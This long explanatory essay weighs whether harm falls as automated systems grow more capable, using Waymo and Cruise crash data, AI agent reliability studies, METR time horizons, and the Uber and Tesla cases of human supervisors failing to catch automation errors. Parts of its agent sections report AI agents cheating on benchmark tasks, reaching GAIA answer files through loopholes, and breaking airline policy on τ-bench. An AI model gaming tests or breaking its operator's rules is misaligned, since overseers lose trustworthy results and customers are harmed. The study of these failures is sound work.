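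The choice of human benchmark makes more difference. In San Francisco, Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues' figures give 76% fewer injury crashes and only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's comparison is closer to like-for-like, but it depends on a statistical model of how risk varies from street to street.

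The average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average does not make a system "safe", and that one could reasonably compare it instead with how well a human can drive. But nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. The average is still the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes a fleet prevents, provided its passengers would otherwise have travelled with average drivers.

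Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think the comparison mostly shows the value of new cars with expensive sensors, and reflects automatic emergency braking more than good driving software. The second Swiss Re study tested this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, each two percentage points less than its advantage over all human-driven cars. Emergency braking also mainly prevents cars from hitting the one in front, whereas Waymo's largest reductions are at intersections.

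An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate for driverless taxis. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not a car is occupied, and its reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82%. This is a good reply, but empty cars do reduce injuries, which partly explains why the IIHS found a larger reduction for injury crashes than for crashes in general.

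The objection about limited areas is the strongest. Waymo drives on mapped streets in warm cities, and its published comparison excludes freeways. Nearly half its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Using local human drivers as the benchmark makes the comparison fair for those streets, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter. Waymo has demonstrated competence at a particular task, and a new city or road type changes the task. The results from Atlanta are encouraging, since Waymo had 87% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in its first 8.6 million miles there.

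### Failures that the averages hide

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards can work as public relations, playing down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Injury rates count only the errors that hurt someone, and a car can make a dangerous mistake many times before that happens.

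Waymo cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Passing a stopped bus when no child is crossing doesn't add to the injury rate, even though it is the error the law exists to prevent. A human driver who ignores school buses endangers children on one route, but Waymo's cars all run similar software, so the whole fleet had this fault and could endanger children across the city.

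A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed another weakness of a uniform fleet. When the traffic lights went out, Waymo cars stalled in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that so many asked at once that requests backed up. Remote help that works when one car needs it can fail when hundreds need it at once, so the share of errors that staff fail to catch on ordinary days no longer holds on a day like that.

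In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, opened an inquiry. The collision counts as one injury crash in Waymo's statistics, whether the car was going too fast for a street full of children or no driver could have stopped in time. Investigators can determine which it was, and this matters because Waymo's cars could repeat the same mistake near other schools.

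Waymo does act on faults before they show up in crash rates. According to the Arizona Daily Star, it paused freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no crashes of that kind in Phoenix. It has also made its cars less cautious. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) reports that a Waymo product director said more assertive driving was necessary to expand in busy San Francisco. Police stopped one of the cars for an illegal U-turn. A company can use better driving software to make trips faster instead of reducing crashes, which is another reason why better software does not necessarily lower the crash rate.

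### Other operators

Waymo's results reveal little about how safe its competitors are. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that without mileage nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates. Zoox, a driverless-taxi company owned by Amazon, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, which could be a good record or a terrible one depending on how many miles its vehicles drove. Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025, after the period the study covers, and at first put a safety monitor in each car. Baidu operates mainly in China, outside the American reporting system. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which doesn't require mileage but also doesn't show how often each operator's vehicles crash.

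California required Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to report some of its miles. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco for Uber drivers, test cars with a safety driver, and the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise. The Cruise figures covered about 750,000 driverless miles and the Waymo figures about a million. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

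Teoh and colleagues' analysis of the crash reports also suggests that Cruise's cars drove less well than Waymo's. They judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to warrant a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Among the driverless crashes that met this standard, the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's crashes, and the Waymo car in 16% of Waymo's.

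In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. The car responded badly to an unusual situation, and nobody was aboard to stop it. Cruise failed to report the crash fully to NHTSA, and it stopped driverless operation that month.

Comparing the two companies is closer to the fixed-autonomy test than comparing Waymo with humans. Both ran driverless cars in the same city, so their autonomy was similar, and the company whose cars seem to have been less competent had more crashes per mile. This is the expected pattern if the harm shrinks as capability grows. But the companies drove in different areas and at different hours, which could account for part of the gap, and two operators are a very small sample.

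## Whether AI agents become reliable as fast as they become capable

Police and regulators keep records of car crashes, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how often AI agents go wrong. Most evidence about their errors therefore comes from benchmarks, which usually report only an average success rate.

Two agents can have the same average success rate of 90% but differ in consistency. Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 90 tasks out of 100, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. If both attempt every task five times, the steady agent succeeds all five times on 90% of the tasks, and the erratic agent does so on about 59% (0.9⁵). The steady agent's consistency score is 1, and the erratic agent's is 0.64.

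The erratic agent is the better choice if only the best attempt matters. It has a 99.999% chance of solving a task at least once in five runs, while the steady agent never solves ten of the tasks. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* runs pass@k, and the chance that all *k* runs succeed pass^k. A programmer who can test five drafts of a function and keep one that works benefits from a high pass@k. An airline whose agent answers the same refund question from five customers needs a high pass^k.

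Both agents have the same error probability, p, but the steady agent's owner can catch nearly every error by checking only ten tasks. An agent's consistency and its ability to flag its own doubtful work therefore both affect the uncaught share, u. A rising benchmark score shows that p has fallen on those tasks, but u and the loss per error, L, need to be measured separately.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

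The most thorough study is by Rabanser and colleagues, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel flights. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

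Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where the provider allowed it. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. The team also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed field names and data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check the records for broken rules and rate how serious the result was.

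From these runs they computed twelve metrics, all between 0 and 1, with 1 the best.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*s* − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs' mixes of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average variation in cost, time and calls, relative to their means |
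| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
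| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

The three robustness ratios cannot exceed 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The Brier score alone represents predictability because it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

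Older accounts of the study give different numbers. The draft that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan described in *New Paper* covered 14 models over 18 months, and its formula for outcome consistency contained an error. Any task without five identical outcomes scored 0, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got 0 for that task instead of 0.36. Correcting this could only raise the scores. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 in the draft and ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on the current dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The team also closed three loopholes that let agents find the answers to GAIA tasks, including access to the folder that held the answer file.

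### Which parts of reliability improved

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

On the dashboard's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because even the weakest agent has a fairly high reliability score. Between the least and most reliable agents, the failure rate falls 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, and the distance from perfect reliability falls 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. By this comparison, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

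Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency improved little from one generation of models to the next, and that small models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The leaderboard is slightly more encouraging, as the four most accurate agents also have the most consistent outcomes, at 0.81 to 0.87. Some consistency follows automatically from high accuracy, though, because outcomes have little room to vary when an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The least accurate agent ranks fifth for consistency, at 0.80, because it fails at almost everything, and the lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time.

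All 15 agents were more consistent from run to run in the mix of actions they took (scores of 0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). A different order may lead to an equally good result, but it makes the work harder to review and undo.

Calibration improved markedly, with leaderboard scores running from 0.36 to 0.93 and recent Claude models doing especially well. Discrimination, which matters more for catching errors, did not improve in the same way. Its scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, where random guessing would give 0.5, and the most accurate agent is tied for the lowest. An airline that wanted to send that agent's doubtful cases to a human would learn almost nothing from its stated confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can have this fault. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them, its confidence is right on average but useless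 for finding the failures.

On τ-bench, newer models' confidence generally did more to distinguish the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could noticeably raise their accuracy by skipping tasks on which they had low confidence. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at making this distinction. The team tested only self-reported confidence, and a method that inspects a model's internal workings might do better. Most customers cannot see those workings, so the results are a fair guide to how well the confidence estimates available to them work.

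Most agents recovered from technical problems, such as a tool timing out or a date format changing, though the tests covered only a few of the changes that agents meet in practice. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, with robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. On τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid actions, but on GAIA, a slightly different reading can start the agent on a different web search, and each later step builds on the misunderstanding.

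The newest models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, violations included changing a booking without authorisation, skipping an identity check and letting a customer talk the agent out of the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. Across the leaderboard, the share of tasks without a violation rises from 67% for the least accurate agent to 99% for the most accurate.

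The remaining violations did not clearly become milder. Rabanser and colleagues describe most of them as low to moderate in severity, but nine of the 15 agents have a severity score below 0.5, so their average violation was worse than "medium". One of these nine agents has 79.0% accuracy.

Multiplying the violation rate by the average severity gives the closest figure to harm per task. It falls from 0.23 for the least accurate agent to under 0.005 for the most accurate, a more than 40-fold drop. This is good evidence that the harm shrinks as capability grows. But the figure for the agent with 79.0% accuracy is 0.03, at least five times the figure for the agent with 80.0%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to a particular agent's safety. There were also so few tasks, and an AI judged the results, that a handful of violations more or fewer could change these figures considerably.

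### How errors compound over long tasks

If an agent has to get every step of a task right, its chance of success falls as the number of steps grows. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of completing 70 steps is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. To complete all 70 steps 99% of the time, the agent could fail only about one step in 7,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), applied this reasoning to the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Ord measured a task's length by how many minutes a skilled human needs for it, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this a constant hazard rate. Success then declines in the same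 way as a radioactive substance decays:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

To find the horizon for another success rate, *q*, set S(t) equal to *q* and solve for t:

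T_q = T₅₀ × ln *q* / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of about a quarter, close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data.

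Ord's model fits later AI systems less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first results for Opus 4.5 of a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, *k*, that lets the chance of failure per minute change during a task. If *k* is 1 the hazard is constant, and if *k* is below 1 it declines. Every model Hamilton analysed had a *k* significantly below 1, and most were near 0.6. The formula for the horizon becomes

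T_q = T₅₀ × (ln *q* / ln 0.5)^(1/*k*)

With *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for recent models as of October 2026, which allow a rough test of both versions.

| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Predicted, constant hazard | Predicted, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 95 min | 44 min |
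| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 114 min | 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 232 min | 109 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 124 min | 58 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 110 min | 52 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 min | 336 min | 158 min |

In every case, the constant-hazard model overestimates the 80% horizon and the declining-hazard model is closer. METR reports Mythos Preview's 50% horizon only as at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable. Even at 16 hours, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of more than five hours, well above the measured 3.1 hours.

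A declining hazard means that agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, but worse on short ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about four minutes. With a declining hazard (*k* = 0.6), that length drops to about 15 seconds. The 15-second figure is very uncertain, because METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right at such high success rates, although much useful work requires that reliability.

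### Why the hazard seems to decline

Perhaps agents correct some of their earlier mistakes. Humans seem to be good at this. In METR's data, humans succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their chance of failing had been the same in each minute of work, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%.

Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks have a high hazard per minute and half have a low one. Few attempts at the hard tasks get far, so most long-lasting attempts are at easy tasks. The average hazard therefore falls over time, even though it is constant within each task. Ord had pointed out this possibility in his first essay.

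METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some evidence for it. METR runs each agent six times on each task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would have an outcome consistency of 0. GPT-5's must be at least about two-thirds on these tasks, because it had the same outcome every time on about two-thirds of them.

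Multiplying the success rates of independent steps therefore describes many failures poorly. An agent that lacks a skill will fail at the same step in every run, and trying again will not help. Owners who can test an agent repeatedly on the work it will do can identify many of the tasks it cannot manage. This doesn't work for an owner who gives the agent a new task each day, and the agent often won't give a useful warning, because agents are poor at telling which tasks they will fail.

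### How far to trust the time horizons

METR pays skilled professionals to complete its tasks and uses the time they take as the measure of task length. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, relating the probability of success to the logarithm of task length, and finds the lengths at which that probability is 50% and 80%.

The same curve has to fit both short and long tasks, so a few surprising results at one end can shift the estimate at the other. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model succeeded at about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. The commenter also suspected that failures on tasks shorter than a minute had lowered its 80% horizon. If so, a few odd tasks partly explain the unusually wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons.

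METR has since changed both its tasks and its calculations. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, and its estimates of the 50% horizon were 11% higher for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55% higher for GPT-5. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then reported a fitting mistake; correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Between METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5 and its current table, the model's 50% horizon barely changed, but its 80% horizon rose from 27 to 49 minutes.

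The estimates also become less certain as agents improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its limit. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more. The 80% horizons have narrower intervals because they fall at task lengths where METR has more tasks.

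Cheating has made newer models even harder to measure. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not consider either number robust. METR gave no 80% figure for that model, so Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours is the highest 80% horizon it has published for a named model.

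### Whether greater capability will be enough

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. The 80% horizon, which sets a stricter standard, has been growing as fast as the 50% horizon. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, released about five months apart, the 50% horizon became 3.6 times as long and the 80% horizon 3.8 times. Growth was uneven within that period, as Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled the 50% horizon but lengthened the 80% horizon by less than half.

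A longer 80% horizon means greater reliability on tasks of a fixed length. Claude Opus 4.5 fails at 20% of 49-minute tasks. Fitting METR's type of curve to Mythos Preview's two horizons gives a failure rate of about 8% on the same tasks. Someone who switches to Mythos Preview and keeps assigning 49-minute tasks would therefore see failures fall by more than half. But if they move on to three-hour tasks because the new model can do them, the failure rate is still 20%, and each failure wastes or damages more work.

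This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' findings. METR measures how often agents fail on tasks of a given length, and that rate is falling quickly. The metrics that have hardly improved measure how failures are distributed and whether the agent can recognise them.

These metrics may still matter once agents hardly ever fail, even though high accuracy brings high consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. Under their formula, an agent with 99% average success must already have an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)² = 0.96. But at 10,000 tasks a year it would still fail about 100 times, and nothing guarantees that it would recognise those failures or that they would be minor.

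*New Paper* estimates that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unreliability stops being a problem, and doubts that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. A straight-line projection of the paper's own reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but the paper rejects this projection because it expects the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

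The time horizons give a rough idea of how long each step might take. With *k* = 0.6, cutting the failure rate tenfold on tasks of a fixed length requires a 50% horizon about 46 times as long, or five and a half doublings. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 129 days, that would take about two years. The rate may change, and the estimate depends on the part of the curve that researchers know least about. Still, it suggests that very high reliability on tasks of a given length will arrive years after the 50% horizon first reaches that length, even if progress stays fast.

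Whether agents should be consistent in every respect is also debatable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas each time is of little use, and an agent that varies its approach may get around an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed plan. Rabanser and colleagues let users drop metrics that don't suit their work. A high score for consistent outcomes can also mean that an agent fails at the same tasks every time. Such failures are easier to plan for, but they are just as harmful if nobody has noticed them.

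A more serious problem is that the tests were narrow. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. They did not test commercial products such as Claude Code, which might be more reliable. Some of the apparent unreliability also came from faulty tasks in τ-bench. When they removed those tasks, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, because correct answers no longer counted as confident mistakes. On the other hand, setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

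METR's tasks are self-contained, automatically scored, and cover little beyond software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR acknowledges that very few of them penalize mistakes. An agent can break something and try again without losing anything that matters. In a live database, the first mistake may do the harm, so a success rate on METR's tasks may overstate how safely the agent would do similar work there.

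Data from AI companies suggest that agents can handle much longer tasks on benchmarks than in real work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeeded 80% of the time on internal tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam adds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would imply.

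Part of the difference comes from how people measure task length. METR's contractors don't know the project, while a company's own engineers may finish the same job up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because researchers who trust a better agent may give it vaguer or harder work, so a nine-minute task in October may be harder than one in June.

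## What happens when a person must catch the system's errors

People monitor an automated system less carefully when it usually works, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. A driver whose car drifts out of its lane every few miles watches it closely, but may start glancing at a phone once the car has gone a thousand miles without a mistake. As errors become rarer, the share that goes uncaught, u, grows, and this rise can outweigh the fall in the error probability, p.

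### How a better system can do more harm

For a supervised car, the rate of uncaught failures per mile is the failure rate per mile times the chance that the driver misses a failure, as in these three invented systems.

| System | Fails once every | Share the driver misses | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 miles | 0.1% | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Better | 1,000 miles | 20% | 2 per 10,000 miles |
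| Excellent | 1 million miles | 100% (nobody is watching) | 1 per million miles |

The better system is the most dangerous of the three. It fails a hundredth as often as the weak one, but its driver misses a share of failures 200 times as large, so uncaught failures happen twice as often. For it to be as safe as the weak system, its driver could miss no more than 10% of its failures.

The rise must eventually end, because the share of failures that drivers miss can grow at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%. A system that fails less than once every 5,000 miles is safer than the better system in the table even if its driver is asleep, and one that fails less than once every 10,000 miles is also safer than the weak system. Removing the driver before systems are that reliable would make things worse, because even an inattentive driver prevents most of the harm. With nobody watching, the better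 system would have 10 uncaught failures per 10,000 miles instead of two.

The driver has the same duty to watch a weak system and a better one, so the two formally have the same autonomy, but the better system drives for long stretches with nobody checking it. This gives it more autonomy than anyone decided it should have, and the extra harm comes from that increase.

### Why people stop watching

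*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch for anything unusual, which people do badly. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

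An operator who does notice a fault may be too out of practice to deal with it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. This skill fades without use. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only an automatic response would work. She argued that if engineers could not provide a reliable one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

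Experiments broadly support her argument. Researchers pooled 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, from systems that only gathered or analysed information to systems that chose an action and carried it out. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

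The decline after a breakdown was much steeper, with a rank correlation of −0.90, when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, but that figure comes from only two experiments. The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. Rank correlations also show only the direction of an effect, so we cannot infer from them whether an inattentive driver misses 2% of failures or 20%.

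These experiments varied how much the automation did, whereas the table above varies how often it fails. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The report concludes that better automation makes its operators more likely to become complacent.

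The effect may not carry over to every kind of work. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments can predict how people will perform with complex systems, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies, but not all, found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Complacency is a well-documented risk, but its size depends on the task and the system's design.

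People who approve an AI agent's commands may become complacent in the same way. In the Anthropic test described earlier, testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but each session contained only one, so the test cannot show whether people miss a larger share of errors when an agent makes fewer. To find out, researchers would have to vary how often the agent errs and compare the results.

### The death in Tempe

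On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The software was driving, and a trained Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to step in if it failed. According to the NTSB, the employee had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to other object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely met people who did. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency but held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because of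 false alarms and to let the operator take over. By then the software could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. This time she looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

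Uber had also weakened its checks on the operator. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's behaviour. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the camera facing the operator. When Uber did check, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to expect more violations.

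The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Streaming a television show is a deliberate choice, more than a lapse of attention, but it's hard to imagine anyone doing it in a car that needed correcting every few miles.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly, but Tesla's drivers are ordinary customers without the training Uber's operators received. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped.

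NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
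| Crash involved the test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded (another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not fully engaged, or unclear) | 377 | 15 |

The 211 crashes into something ahead are the strongest evidence of inattention. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. That time was at least five seconds in 59 cases and more than ten seconds in 19 of those. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. They had all met Tesla's requirements for showing attention, so those requirements were a poor test of it.

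Besides misjudging how good a system is, drivers can misjudge what it is doing at a given moment, as in the accidental switch-offs. A driver who turned the wheel firmly enough could cancel the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering it. NHTSA studied 55 crashes of this type in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off.

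The regulator also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on what the system would do. It thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, which ended the investigation, refers to a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. A manufacturer's choices about names, warnings and monitoring therefore affect u, however good the driving software is.

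None of this shows what share of the system's mistakes drivers failed to catch. The investigation started from crashes, so it left out the mistakes that drivers corrected in time. The crash files would look the same whether drivers corrected nine mistakes or 999 for every one that led to a crash.

### The recall and the Benavides verdict

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2.03 million cars in the United States, covering every model it had equipped with Autopilot there. Tesla accepted in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, though Digital Trends reports that the company disagreed with the regulator's analysis and described the recall as voluntary. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks, and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

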